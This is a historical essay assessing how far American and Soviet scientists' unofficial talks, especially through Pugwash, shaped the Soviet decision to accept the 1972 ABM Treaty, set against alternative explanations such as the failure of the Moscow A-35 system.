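On 23 March 1983, President Ronald Reagan called on American scientists to find a way to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete." His program became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). Critics called it Star Wars because it relied heavily on weapons in space, which the ABM Treaty banned.

In April a group of Soviet scientists responded with an open appeal to colleagues around the world, reprinted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Arms Control Scams and Legislating Arms Control* (1983). The signers declared that no effective defense existed in a nuclear war and that creating one was practically impossible. They wrote that a missile defense would hardly help a country under sudden massive attack, but would suit an attacker who wanted to weaken the other side's retaliation. They added that it might also set off a more dangerous arms race. Wiesner and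 York had made much the same points in 1964, and Aleksandr Shchukin had resisted most of them in Moscow in 1967.

The appeal is good evidence that Soviet scientists were using the American case by 1983, but not of when or how they had come to believe it, because their government also wanted to stop SDI. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, had already answered Reagan in *Pravda* on 27 March.

Jeremy Stone, the Federation's director, and Frank von Hippel, its chairman, wrote back to Anatoly Aleksandrov, the president of the Soviet Academy. They assured him that the Federation still held the views behind the ABM Treaty and that most American scientists agreed. They recalled that scientists from the two countries had begun discussing the subject more than 20 years earlier. They named Artsimovich, Andrei Sakharov "and later" Millionshchikov among the Soviet academicians who had supported limits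 early on.

The order of the names may help date Millionshchikov's change of mind. Sakharov wrote to the Soviet leadership against missile defense in July 1967. If Millionshchikov turned against it after that, he did so at least three years later than Murray Gell-Mann's story about Dubna would suggest. A later date would fit the record of December 1967, when he was still defending the official position. But Stone and von Hippel were writing a diplomatic letter, and they had another reason to mention Sakharov. The Soviet government had exiled him to the closed city of Gorky, and in protest, the Federation had largely refused to deal with the Soviet embassy since 1980.

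Aleksandrov answered on 28 June that the Academy's Presidium had discussed the letter and received it well, and that he was circulating it to all the members. The extract in the Federation of American Scientists' *US-Soviet Relations Setback by KAL 007 Disaster* (1983) includes his support for the ABM Treaty but no comment on who had persuaded whom.

Von Hippel later remembered the Soviet appeal differently. In April 1995 he told Metta Spencer, a Canadian sociologist, that the Soviet scientists had written "in effect" that Americans had convinced them an anti-missile race would be counterproductive, and had asked, "Have you changed your mind?" (Spencer, *von Hippel, Frank and Sakharov, Andrei*, 1995). *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* (von Hippel, 2013) omits "in effect" and says the letter itself described how American physicists had convinced senior Soviet physicists in the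 late 1960s, and that the Soviet scientists then asked in it whether the Americans had changed their minds. *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) repeats the question.

The recollection is in the American reply. The appeal as the Federation printed it contains neither the recollection nor the question. Von Hippel's account of who sent the appeal also changed. In 1995 he said that it came from a group in the Academy that was not identical to the Committee of Soviet Scientists, which opposed SDI. In 2013 and 2026 he attributed it to the committee, which did not exist until 19 May 1983, a month after the Federation had replied.

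A second letter, or a private message sent with the appeal, might explain the difference. But the 2026 article quotes the Federation's reply of 18 April as the answer to the question, and that reply was to the appeal. Stone remembered only that the Soviets had brought "a big petition" saying that Reagan's plan was terrible. Unless another document turns up, the exchange is evidence that two well-informed Americans believed in 1983 that Americans had changed Soviet minds in the 1960s, not Soviet testimony that they had.

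### A footnote and two articles

Raymond Garthoff's footnote on Artsimovich and Millionshchikov appeared the next year, in a Brookings Institution book on missile defense. Few Americans were better placed to know, since Garthoff had helped brief Paul Doty's group before it went to Moscow in December 1967 and had dealt with Soviet negotiators throughout SALT. He also knew the people at the Federation. In April 1983, the month of its letter to Aleksandrov, he defended the treaty at a Federation press conference. The letter and the footnote may therefore not be independent, since people in the same small circle could have heard the story from one another.

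In November 1989 *Physics Today* published two articles that brought the claim to a much larger audience of scientists. In one, von Hippel based his claim about the two academicians on Garthoff's footnote and did not cite the letter he and Stone had sent six years earlier.

The other article was by Yevgeny Velikhov, a Soviet fusion physicist who held Millionshchikov's old post as a vice president of the Academy. According to the summary of Velikhov (1989), in *Science and Scientists for a Nuclear-Weapon-Free World*, Soviet scientists persuaded their leaders to play down missile defense during the 1970s and 1980s. His claim differed from von Hippel's, with which it is sometimes grouped, because he credited Soviet scientists with persuading the leaders and most of the period he described came after the ABM Treaty. He wrote that scientists in the two countries had sometimes worked independently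 and sometimes influenced each other, directly or indirectly. He was also advising the Soviet leader at the time, so he had an interest in showing that scientists gave good advice.

### A participant who doubted the conversion

Stone had as much reason as anyone to believe that Americans had changed Soviet minds, because he had spent years trying to change them. In 1963, as a young mathematician, he wrote a paper arguing that the Soviet Union should not build an ABM system because the United States would then build one too. The Study Group offered him $1,000 to present it at its first session in Massachusetts. From 1966 to 1970, he and his wife went to the Soviet Union every year at their own expense so that he could lecture on the subject, and she learned Russian for the trips.

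Jeremy Stone described how his paper was received in an interview, Spencer's *Jeremy Stone (FAS), 1995*. General Nikolai Talensky told the meeting that Stone was giving the Soviets an ultimatum, and that they would walk out if he repeated it. Marshall Shulman explained that Stone meant it as a warning, not a threat. Stone then showed Millionshchikov a passage in which Artsimovich had said that defenses might someday be worse than offenses. Millionshchikov replied at once that "Artsimovich always disagrees with everyone else."

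Spencer mentioned that Joseph Rotblat said he could pinpoint when Millionshchikov and Artsimovich had changed their position, and credited Pugwash with the change. Stone answered that knowing when they changed did not mean that Pugwash had caused the change. Stone, who called the Soviet scientists "the transmission belt," thought they had understood the argument almost as soon as they heard it, and had repeated the official line until they sensed that the government would tolerate another view.

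Stone's explanation would allow for Millionshchikov having private doubts in 1964 and still defending the official line in 1967. But it weakens the usual argument for the scientists' influence. If they changed what they said only after opinion in the government had begun to shift, that change cannot show that they caused the shift. Stone did not say exactly what caused the shift, but he pointed to his own lobbying and that of a growing number of other Americans, including Robert McNamara.

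Stone also remembered how the Soviet scientist Vasilii Emelyanov made the argument against missile defense acceptable at home. Emelyanov wrote articles in which he told the Americans that defenses were good, and they replied that capitalists wanted ABM systems because they would make a lot of money from them. Few American physicists would have put it that way, but a Soviet editor could print it. Some of the well-dressed people at Stone's Moscow lectures would not give their names, and he assumed they worked in the weapons industry. He told them that the United States was richer and did not worry about the cost.

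Stone's testimony has its own weaknesses. He dated the Massachusetts session to 1963 at one point and to 1964 at another. He said he was the first to present the argument to the Soviets, although Jack Ruina and Gell-Mann had brought their paper to Udaipur about five months earlier. He was also, in a sense, a rival of Pugwash, which had thought him too young to invite. Still, his main point reduced the credit due to everyone who had argued with the Soviet scientists, including himself.

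### The campaign against Star Wars

The scientists' joint work in the 1980s is much better documented than their talks in the 1960s. Velikhov chaired the Committee of Soviet Scientists. His three deputies were Roald Sagdeev, who directed the Academy's Space Research Institute; Sergei Kapitsa, the son of the physicist who had questioned the Americans in December 1967; and Andrei Kokoshin, a military historian at Georgi Arbatov's institute.

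The Academy invited the Federation to Moscow that November. Stone and von Hippel went with John Holdren and John Pike. Stone wrote in his memoir of the trip, *FAS Visit to Moscow initiates Star Wars Dialogue* (Federation of American Scientists, 1983), that the Academy's staff obviously did not remember his visits in the 1960s, although a disarmament specialist at Arbatov's institute did. On the visitors' first full day, Sagdeev told them that the Soviet Union could not afford to match American spending on missile defense and would "have its own approach." He said that adding missiles and warheads would be cheaper and more effective. Sagdeev already understood this argument, which American scientists had made to their Soviet colleagues in 1964.

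The Soviet scientists put their advice in writing. In 1983 Velikhov led a critical review of Soviet proposals for missile defense with lasers. In 1984 Sagdeev and Kokoshin led a group that recommended an "asymmetric response," in which the Soviet Union would develop countermeasures rather than try to copy SDI. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the group concluded that even a marginally effective system would be enormously expensive, that fairly cheap passive countermeasures could make the defender's problem more than ten times harder, and that the attacker could also strike the defender's beam weapons directly.

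The advice reached Mikhail Gorbachev. Velikhov accompanied him to Britain in December 1984, when Gorbachev was a rising member of the party leadership, and became a close adviser after the trip. Gorbachev took power in March 1985 and told *Time* that September that the American plan was "sheer fantasy" but also dangerous, because it could speed up the arms race in every field. Over the next two years, according to von Hippel's 2013 account, the Soviet Union phased out most of the comparable programs Gorbachev had inherited.

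Velikhov also used foreign visitors to weaken the American case for SDI. The Pentagon had published drawings of what it said were parts of a large Soviet missile defense program. One showed a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, which was farther from the border than the treaty allowed. In 1987 Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, brought members of Congress and journalists to see it, and the Soviet government later began to tear it down. In 1989 Cochran and von Hippel visited a laser site at Sary Shagan, in Kazakhstan. They found a set of ruby lasers with a total output of about 100 watts and another laser of 20 kilowatts. An American weapons expert who saw pictures of them called them "toys." The United States was then testing a laser of about a megawatt.

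By then the dispute over SDI had lost much of its importance for arms control. The Soviet government had long refused to make deep cuts in offensive missiles unless the United States stayed within the ABM Treaty. At a forum in Moscow in February 1987, Sakharov and Stone urged the government to drop this condition, arguing that SDI would fail anyway. Kokoshin defended the official position in a debate with Sakharov. That same month Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest advisers, recommended separating the two subjects, and Gorbachev soon agreed. In December he and Reagan signed a treaty eliminating their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Since Yakovlev gave the same advice as Sakharov, it is uncertain even here how much the scientists influenced the decision.

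The American contribution to the Soviet studies is also uncertain. In 1995 von Hippel told Spencer he suspected that Richard Garwin had done the most to teach the Soviet scientists about countermeasures, though he added that the Soviets deserved credit for their own decisions. In 2013 he wrote without qualification that Garwin had played a key role. But von Hippel and colleagues report that before Reagan's speech, the Soviet leadership had asked Velikhov to help review plans for missile defense in space, and that the reviews had exposed the plans' weaknesses. Garwin may therefore have refined an argument that Soviet physicists had already worked out.

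Sometimes the Americans were useful mainly for political reasons. Von Hippel realized that Soviet reformers wanted him to provide foreign support for ideas they already held. On the way to a meeting with Gorbachev in 1987, Kokoshin made sure that von Hippel's speech included a proposal for less threatening armies in Europe. That October, at Kokoshin's urging, von Hippel and three European specialists wrote to Gorbachev about the idea. A month later Gorbachev replied that he was thinking along similar lines. Even with both letters, a historian could not easily tell whether the foreigners had influenced Gorbachev or his advisers had recruited them to support a policy he already favored.

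In the 1980s Velikhov, a well-placed Soviet academician, took a technical case against missile defense to the country's leader and affected what the country built. This makes the claim about Millionshchikov more plausible, but Velikhov's position was much stronger. He was a personal adviser to a leader who wanted to end the arms race, and there is no comparable evidence about Millionshchikov's relations with Brezhnev or Kosygin. Velikhov's committee was also defending a treaty its government had signed, whereas in 1964 official policy favored missile defense.

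The campaign against SDI may also have affected memories of the earlier campaign. Von Hippel was taking part in the fight against SDI when he first wrote about the meetings of the 1960s. The ABM Treaty was then in danger, and its history was useful to both groups of scientists.

### Three scholarly accounts

Political scientists took up the subject in the 1990s, when many of them were asking whether ideas could change what states did, independently of military power. Emanuel Adler's article *The emergence of cooperation* explains the treaty through the influence of an epistemic community, meaning a network of experts with recognized knowledge of a subject who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a preferred policy. He argues that because no nuclear war had been fought, leaders had no experience to guide them and depended on the experts' abstract models of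 how one might start.

In Adler's account, the experts were American and formed several factions with some common ground. The US government selected their ideas as the basis for negotiation, the ideas spread to the Soviet Union, and the two governments built them into the treaty. Meetings between scientists are only one way the ideas could have spread. McNamara's lunch with Kosygin at Glassboro and the American delegation's arguments at SALT would also fit his account.

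The American half of this account has better evidence, since McNamara and Lyndon Johnson both used the scientists' reasoning with Kosygin. Henry Kissinger fits the account less well because he privately rejected part of that reasoning, so the government that signed the treaty had not fully accepted the theory the treaty is supposed to embody.

The German political scientist Bernd Kubbig gave the meetings themselves a larger role. In a 1996 study of Pugwash, the Study Group and the treaty, he described the scientists as communicators who had changed the Soviet position. In a German journal of American studies, Kubbig (1998) called them icebreakers, both in the Cold War generally and during the Vietnam War, and drew on sources that nobody had yet examined systematically. He concluded from these sources that Pugwash was important as a forum but had limits. The December 1967 meeting, which included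 detailed exchanges on missile defense and a day on Vietnam, supports both judgments.

Matthew Evangelista asked why the Soviet state would respond to foreign scientists, and he based his explanation on how governments are organized. In an open system like the American one, outsiders can easily find someone in power to listen, but they must then build a coalition large enough to win. A centralized state gives outsiders very few ways to reach those in power, but if they do persuade the leader, few independent institutions can block the decision.

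The best evidence for this theory comes from later events. Evangelista (1995), in *The paradox of state strength*, examined nuclear testing and missile defense in the 1980s and after. As the Soviet system opened up after 1989, activists could promote their policies more freely but had less success getting them carried out. Velikhov's access to Gorbachev had influenced policy more than the freedom to campaign did.

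Evangelista applied the theory to the whole Cold War in *Unarmed Forces*. The book covers several issues, including nuclear testing and the size of the Soviet army, so that he could compare cases where policy became more moderate with cases where it did not. This comparison is valuable because a writer who studied only the ABM Treaty would be choosing a success and then looking for the scientists' part in it. One chapter on the Brezhnev years, "Nothing More to Talk About," covers nuclear testing.

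His explanation of the ABM Treaty holds only if a series of steps took place. Rani Martin, a researcher on unofficial diplomacy, examined much of his evidence in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2022). The table combines that evidence with the records of the meetings.

| Step | Evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Americans argued against missile defense to Soviet scientists from 1963–64 | Letters and conference records of the time; Millionshchikov's own remarks in December 1967 | Documented |
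| Millionshchikov came to agree | Two Americans who met him before and after | Remembered, and in tension with the December 1967 record |
| Other Soviet participants came to agree | Artsimovich's early sympathy; otherwise an extension from Millionshchikov's case | Mostly inferred |
| The scientists could reach the leaders | Their posts, and their superiors' ties to the leadership | Documented |
| They used this access to argue against ABM systems | Very little direct evidence | Inferred |
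| Officials learned of the argument from the meetings | Generals and weapons officials in the room in December 1967; probable reports by a KGB officer | Attendance documented, effect inferred |
| Leaders accepted the argument | Soviet statements in public and at SALT | Words documented, belief inferred |
| The argument led them to sign | The weakness of other explanations, in Evangelista's judgment | Inferred |

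The evidence is thinnest for the link between the scientists and the leaders, on which the theory most depends. Martin says that Mstislav Keldysh, the president of the Academy, argued for a policy based on deterrence at an important meeting on Soviet missile forces. Millionshchikov, as his deputy, could have influenced him. But the meeting was about offensive weapons, and Keldysh, a mathematician who had worked on Soviet rockets for years, could have reached that view without Pugwash.

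The clearest known appeal to the Soviet leadership was a letter from Sakharov, who had never attended the meetings. Stone recalled that Sakharov was impressed to learn that Americans had begun their campaign four years before the letter.

Evangelista's evidence about what the participants thought comes largely from the participants themselves. The 1995 article cites interviews with Ruina in 1988, Rotblat in 1990, Stone in 1991 and Doty in 1993, all at least sixteen years after the treaty. Ruina and Doty had led the effort to persuade the Soviets, and Rotblat had helped run Pugwash from the start. The article also cites Velikhov's 1989 piece and an interview with him.

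Later writers cited Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces*. In 2013 von Hippel referred readers to it and several other books for supporting material, and the 2026 article he wrote with Sagdeev and Cochran also cites it. Martin relied on it for most of her evidence. Much of the account that these works share goes back to the memories of a few Americans, so the works do not confirm it independently. The reviews also came partly from inside the movement. Herbert Abrams, who praised the book warmly in *Physics Today*, was a radiologist active in the international physicians' campaign against nuclear war, one of the groups Evangelista had studied.

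### What the archives hold

Later historians of Pugwash have been more cautious, partly because of the state of its records. Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, notes that the meetings were private, that the organization had a complicated structure of national groups, and that it kept no central archive. Researchers have to assemble the story from the papers of individual scientists, national committees and governments. For basic facts such as who attended, they still turn to the histories that Rotblat wrote in the 1960s while secretary-general. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse were cautious for similar reasons.

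The records are also fuller on the American side, where they include an account of the December 1967 meeting, the minutes of Johnson's discussions with his science advisers and most of Kissinger's memoranda on SALT. The Soviet papers available to researchers are fullest for the early years of Pugwash. Evangelista's 1995 article cites Central Committee files from 1957 and 1960 to show how the party controlled scientists' foreign contacts, and relies on a conversation with Sagdeev for the procedures of the 1980s, which leaves a gap around the decisions on the ABM Treaty.

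Martin fairly points out that in such a secretive government, a missing record does not mean that a conversation never took place. An unknown private appeal from Millionshchikov to Kosygin is possible, but so is an unknown report from the General Staff that the Moscow system did not work. Such a report would have given Soviet leaders a reason to accept limits that had nothing to do with Pugwash.

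Some of the missing evidence may still exist. Fabian Lüscher found delegation reports for the conferences around 1960. Similar reports on Udaipur, the Study Group's session of June 1964 and the talks of December 1967 would show whether Millionshchikov passed on the American case, and whether he presented it as an error to refute or an idea worth considering.

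## Other explanations of the Soviet decision

Soviet leaders had reasons to limit missile defense that were unrelated to Pugwash. Their own ABM system worked badly and would have been expensive to extend, the Americans had better technology, and American officials were making the same case as the scientists. Leonid Brezhnev and Alexei Kosygin also wanted an agreement with Washington, and Soviet planners increasingly relied on retaliation. These reasons could all be true, but they differ in how much of the decision the scientists' influence might still explain.

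### The system around Moscow

The Soviet program began with a request from the military. In the interview *Исповедь Главного конструктора*, the designer Nikolai Ostapenko recalled that seven marshals asked the party's Central Committee for a defense against ballistic missiles. A technical council considered the request in September 1953. In March 1961 an experimental system at Sary Shagan, in Kazakhstan, shot down a ballistic missile for the first time.

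Grigory Kisunko, whose bureau had built the experimental system, then designed the A-35, the ABM system for Moscow. According to Air Power Australia, a website on military technology, the original plan had 32 launch sites, but the designers cut this to 16 by 1964. Pavel Podvig, a Russian specialist on nuclear forces, describes the reduced design in his dissertation (Podvig (2004), in *Противоракетная оборона как фактор стратегических взаимоотношений СССР/России и США в 1945-2003 гг*). It called for 16 firing complexes at eight positions around the city. Each complex would have eight interceptors and three radars, one to track the incoming missile and two to track the interceptors, and would fire two salvos at the same target. The full system would therefore have had 128 interceptors but could have engaged only 16 warheads.

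The Soviet Union built only half of the planned system. Its eight complexes, with 64 interceptors, could engage at most eight warheads. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *History of Russia's Anti-ballistic Missile (ABM) System* (2002) dates their completion to 1969–70, but Podvig writes that only three were largely finished by June 1970. Unredacted cites the historian Steven Zaloga, who thought the system could cope with six or seven ICBMs and called it "hopelessly inadequate."

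Soviet assessments were more pessimistic. In 1970, as the first American missiles with MIRV entered service, one assessment found that the A-35 could not protect Moscow from even a single missile. Each Minuteman III carried three warheads, and intercepting each warhead would have required a separate complex. An upgraded version went on duty in 1979. In a secret 1985 memo, translated in Podvig's *Very modest expectations* (2012), Soviet officials rated the upgrade as able to stop one ballistic missile "from some directions."

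The original A-35 never carried live interceptors. When crews began trial operation in December 1974, the launchers held weighted dummies.

Soviet officials had reviewed the program several times before the treaty. Much of the argument concerned Aurora, Kisunko's plan to extend the defense to the whole country in three stages and stop up to 300 warheads.

| Date | Reviewers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
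| November 1965 | Defense Council | Criticized Aurora's high cost and its lack of a worked-out way to pick out decoys, but ordered more design work |
| September 1967 | Commission drawn from several ministries | Rejected Aurora and two rival radar designs because none could pick out decoys |
| November–December 1968 | Radio Industry Ministry's technical council and a coordinating council | Rejected a plan to upgrade the A-35 in stages |
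| Winter of 1969–70 | Chief designers, armed forces, industry and Academy of Sciences | Concluded that nobody could build a defense of the whole country, but approved work on stopping a single target |

American analysts did not know how troubled the program was. In the year of the first review, the CIA's *NIE 11-3-65* (1965) estimated that the Soviet Union could be defending 20 to 30 areas by 1975.

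The last review took place between the first and second rounds of SALT. Podvig concludes that Moscow accepted limits chiefly because it recognized it could not build a nationwide missile defense. In his view, both governments had already given up trying to build one, and the treaty mostly put that decision into law.

This explanation is the strongest alternative to the scientists' account, but it is incomplete. Moscow first proposed talks covering ABM systems in March 1966. Only a few months earlier, according to Podvig, Soviet leaders, officers and industrialists had assumed that engineers could and must solve the problem of a massed attack with decoys. The failure of the Moscow system also explains why the Soviet Union would lose little by accepting limits, but not why it wanted a treaty, since a government can abandon a bad weapon on its own. If Soviet leaders thought that no missile defense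 could work, they had no reason to bargain over the American one either. The scientists' argument about stability could have been the further reason they needed.

Some officials also remained hopeful about new technology. In May 1968, eight months after a commission had rejected Aurora, the government made Kisunko general designer of a defense for the whole country. Agreed Statement D, in an annex to the treaty, says that if either side created ABM systems based on "other physical principles," the two governments would discuss specific limits on them. RIAC's *Disarmament in History and at Present*, an essay from a Moscow think tank, says the Soviet side insisted on this statement because it was developing a laser at Sary Shagan. The head of the laser project had relatives among the country's top leaders. Aleksandr Shchukin's 1971 objections to banning future systems fit this account. Leaders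 who had fully accepted the argument about stability should have wanted to ban an effective laser even more than a poor interceptor, so Agreed Statement D also counts against the idea that the scientists had persuaded them.

### Who supplied the pessimism

Even if Soviet officials decided for technical reasons, the scientists may have influenced them by convincing them that missile defense could not work. The American paper at Udaipur in January 1964 argued this, in addition to making the argument about the arms race.

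But Soviet engineers had found the main problems earlier. In 1961 and 1962 they exploded nuclear weapons at high altitude to see whether the experimental system's radars could still track their targets, and learned how hard interception would be under those conditions. A Soviet institute had been working on penetration aids since 1958. In tests that began in the summer of 1961, the experimental system could generally tell a warhead from the institute's decoys, but the engineers expected the decoys to improve. By 1967 penetration aids were in service on the R-36, a heavy Soviet ICBM.

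Kisunko's bureau proposed distinguishing warheads from decoys by setting off a nuclear explosion among the approaching objects and using radar to track how each one moved afterward. A heavy warhead and a light decoy would react differently, so the defense could fire at the warhead. The bureau began studying the decoy problem in 1966 and found that it could not completely solve the problem.

The armed forces could judge these results for themselves because in 1961 they had set up a research institute that tested missile defenses independently of the designers. After trials in 1971, industry wanted the military to accept the A-35, but the military demanded that industry take it back and fix it. The military agreed to operate the system without formally accepting it, and got construction stopped.

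In January 1970 the Radio Industry Ministry merged its missile-defense and early-warning organizations into one enterprise. Deputy minister Vladimir Markov became head of the enterprise, with Kisunko as his deputy for science, according to V. N. Moiseenko's memoir of one of its design bureaus. Podvig thinks the ministry wanted to move its resources to early-warning radars because it had no ABM project that could keep its factories busy. A ministry that might have fought the treaty therefore had less reason to do so. Podvig later argued more generally, in *Missile defense in Russia* (2017), that available technology and resources drove Soviet missile defense more than strategy did.

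None of this required help from American physicists. Still, the Academy of Sciences was represented at the review in the winter of 1969–70, within a few months of the Study Group's session in Moscow. Podvig does not name the Academy's representatives. If Mikhail Millionshchikov or Lev Artsimovich was among them, he could have used what he had heard from the Americans to support doubts that Soviet engineers already had. That would have been a small contribution, since the reviewers had been rejecting designs for more than two years.

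### Cost and the American lead

Cost played some part in the decision. The Defense Council worried about the price of Aurora in 1965, and William Foster had argued partly on grounds of cost when he first raised the subject with Anatoly Dobrynin in 1964. According to Dobrynin's memoirs, as quoted by Nazarkin, Foster said a major ABM system would cost at least $15 billion to $20 billion.

But the Soviet government rarely let cost stop a strategic weapon in those years. Podvig notes that designers of such weapons almost never mention a shortage of funds, and that the State Bank paid for much of the research with special credits outside the budget. In 1967 the Soviet Union deployed 368 new ICBMs, about one a day. The treaty also saved little money at first, because the Moscow system stayed in place and work on its successor continued. Cost more plausibly explains why the government would give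 up a system that engineers already doubted. It would also have given Soviet scientists an argument that officials could accept without agreeing that defense was dangerous.

Fear of the American program better explains why Moscow wanted a treaty and not just an end to its own spending. The United States had completed the design of Nike-X by 1965, and Soviet specialists knew by the end of the decade that the Americans were ahead. A treaty limiting both countries to small systems would stop the United States from using its better technology. The Soviet delegation's complaints about Safeguard, and its later interest in a separate ABM agreement, fit this explanation well.

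Podvig is skeptical of this explanation. He finds that Soviet officials did not regard American missile defense as the main threat to their forces and saw no need to answer it with more missiles than they were already building. When SALT opened, he writes, the Soviet side said it could accept unlimited ABM systems, limited ones or a complete ban. A government badly frightened by Safeguard would probably not have offered to leave ABM systems unlimited, unless it was hiding its concern to get a better bargain.

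If fear of the American lead did drive the Soviet decision, Soviet leaders needed to accept only the half of the scientists' argument that concerned American defenses, and they could have worked that half out for themselves.

### Leaders who wanted a treaty

Soviet indifference among the three options fits better with the idea that Brezhnev and Kosygin wanted an arms agreement and did not much mind what it covered. Rani Martin, who examined the rival explanations closely in a 2022 study of Pugwash and the treaty, accepts that the desire for an agreement was a strong motive. An agreement would improve relations with Washington and show that the two governments could deal with each other as equals.

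The course of the talks supports this. At the start, the Soviets mainly demanded that American weapons based near Soviet territory be counted, and Washington refused. The two sides disagreed widely on offensive weapons in general. According to Podvig, missile defense was the least contentious subject, so the negotiators concentrated on it. He describes the Soviet response to the American offer of a complete ban on missile defense as neutral, and thinks the two governments might have agreed to one if the Americans had persisted.

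However, a wish for some agreement cannot explain why Soviet leaders accepted these particular terms. Martin doubts that this wish would have been enough if they had still expected to build a good defense, because they would have been giving up something valuable. The explanation is much stronger when combined with the failure of the A-35, since the leaders could please Washington by signing a treaty that gave up a nationwide defense they could not build anyway.

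On that combined account, the scientists had almost no role in Moscow but did have one in Washington. The Soviet Union concentrated on ABM systems partly because the Americans cared so much about them. American scientists had helped create that concern by advising presidents and campaigning against Safeguard, neither of which required meeting Soviet colleagues.

### What the Politburo's commission knew

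American officials had been making the argument about stability to Soviet leaders since 1964. In November 1969 the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, set up a commission to supervise SALT. Dmitrii Ustinov, the party secretary for the defense industry, chaired it. The other members were Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko, Defense Minister Andrei Grechko, Military-Industrial Commission head Leonid Smirnov, KGB head Yuri Andropov, and Academy of Sciences president Mstislav Keldysh. The group later became known as the Big Five.

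Savel'yev and Detinov, who took part in this process from 1969, later wrote a book about it, *The Big Five* (1995). Podvig, probably relying on their account, writes that many members of the group first had a chance to study the argument that missile defense could be destabilizing when they analyzed the results of the first round of SALT, about six years after Udaipur.

If he is right, this is some of the strongest evidence against the scientists' influence. Generals and officials of the Military-Industrial Commission had listened to the Americans in Moscow in December 1967, yet the argument had apparently not reached many of the people who would decide the Soviet position. Those decision-makers learned it from American negotiators, or from Soviet diplomats who reported the negotiators' remarks.

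Gromyko cannot have been hearing the argument for the first time, because he had answered it in detail early in 1967. Keldysh may have known it for years through Millionshchikov. Podvig himself thinks the Soviet government had not examined how ABM systems would affect the number of offensive weapons, so Kosygin's reply at Glassboro does not show a considered preference for defense. Even so, the account suggests that any influence the scientists had before 1970 reached only a few people.

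American officials also had trouble persuading Moscow because they represented the rival government and were asking the Soviet Union to limit a weapon it had started to build first. Kosygin heard the case from Robert McNamara in person and was not convinced. Martin argues that Soviet scientists trusted their American colleagues more than Soviet leaders could trust American officials. A commission member who wondered whether the argument was a trick could have asked Keldysh, who could have asked Millionshchikov. The scientists would then have given leaders a reason to take the American case seriously, but nobody has found a record of such a conversation.

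Podvig nevertheless writes that the unofficial talks played an essential role in helping the two countries reach a common approach to offensive and defensive weapons, and that there is every reason to think they influenced later discussions. He cites one work for this and gives no example. His detailed history of the Soviet program hardly mentions the scientists, and it is much stronger evidence than his brief praise of them.

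### A turn toward retaliation

The political scientist David Holloway, on whom Martin relies, found that Soviet strategy changed during the 1960s. Planners had intended to strike first if they saw an American attack coming. They increasingly wanted to deter an attack by keeping the ability to retaliate after it, which an American missile defense could weaken.

A dispute over missile design shows how the change came about. American MIRVs threatened to destroy Soviet missiles in their silos, and in 1967 Soviet studies recommended making the missiles much harder to destroy. Mikhail Yangel's design bureau proposed strengthening the silos and installing new missiles with MIRVs. Early in 1968 his rival Vladimir Chelomei proposed leaving the silos as they were and giving the existing missile a more powerful warhead.

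The choice between the two designs was also a choice of strategy. Missiles in weak silos are useful mainly to a country that fires first, or that can launch while enemy warheads are still in flight. The Soviet Union could not yet detect an attack early enough to launch before the warheads landed. The quarrel became so bitter that people called it the "little civil war." Yangel's approach won, and the government made the final decisions in 1970 and 1971, while its delegates were negotiating over ABM systems.

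Podvig and Martin disagree about who drove this change. Martin, following Holloway, thinks the military drove much of it. In Podvig's account, the military backed Chelomei because it wanted to keep the option of striking first, while Ustinov and Smirnov backed Yangel. Both men then sat on the commission that supervised SALT. The meeting on missile forces at which Keldysh argued for deterrence may well have been part of the same dispute.

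The need to be able to retaliate gave Soviet leaders a good reason to limit American defenses, but not their own. It could even have been a reason to build interceptors around their silos. Instead, they chose to strengthen the silos and gave missile defense only a minor part in protecting the missiles.

Martin thinks it unlikely that the Pugwash scientists caused such a broad shift, which had several other possible causes. The threat from American MIRVs would probably have been enough to cause it. But leaders who had come to depend on retaliation would have found the American argument about missile defense easier to understand and more relevant to their own forces than Kosygin did in 1967. The scientists may have been offering an argument that the government had no use for until it changed its own plans.

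### How Martin weighed the evidence

Martin's study is the most explicit attempt to judge how much the scientists mattered. It tests six claims that supporters make for unofficial talks.

| Claim | Martin's grade for the Pugwash case |
|---|---|
| The talks produce new policy ideas | No positive evidence |
| They change what participants want | Strong positive evidence |
| Participants would not have changed their minds otherwise | Weak positive evidence |
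| Participants carry the ideas to governments and so change policy | Weak positive evidence |
| The talks spread information and build relationships | None for information, strong for relationships |
| They improve policy through solutions acceptable to both sides | Weak positive evidence |

The strong grade for changed minds rests mainly on Millionshchikov, and it looks too generous beside what he said in December 1967.

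Martin describes two scenarios for the Soviet government's decision and considers them about equally likely. In the first, the leaders' technical advisers all doubted that missile defense would work, so the leaders would have accepted strict limits whether or not they worried about stability. In the second, some advisers were still mistakenly optimistic about missile defense, and the scientists' warnings were crucial. Martin concludes that Pugwash plausibly changed the Soviet position and considers the treaty a major success for unofficial diplomacy.

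One reader found this hard to reconcile with the even odds. Martin also wrote that leaders were already strongly inclined toward limits, which suggested to the reader that the scientists had only made a likely decision somewhat more likely. The reader asked for probabilities instead of phrases like "very large effects."

Some invented numbers show why the request matters. Suppose that the scientists made no difference in the first scenario, but raised the chance of strict limits from 40 to 80 percent in the second. If the two scenarios are equally likely, they raised the chance by 20 percentage points on average. If there is only a 50 percent chance that they put the argument to the leaders, the average increase falls to 10 points. Someone who thinks the treaty greatly reduced the danger of war could still call that a large effect. Martin does not claim that much for the treaty, and doubts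 that it did much directly to slow the arms race. According to Podvig, the number of warheads on Soviet ICBMs rose from about 1,400 at the start of 1974 to almost 5,000 in 1980.

The Soviet reviews make the first scenario more likely than Martin allowed. By early 1970 the designers, the armed forces and industry had agreed that they could not defend the country. The remaining optimism was mostly about lasers and other future systems, which Agreed Statement D did not entirely rule out.

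Another reader, who was writing a doctorate on the history of arms control, objected that a researcher who picks a famous success will tend to find that the method succeeded. Martin replied that the aim was to learn how much such talks can achieve at their best, because a few great successes may account for most of their value. That is a fair reason to study an exceptional case, but it helps only if the talks caused the success.

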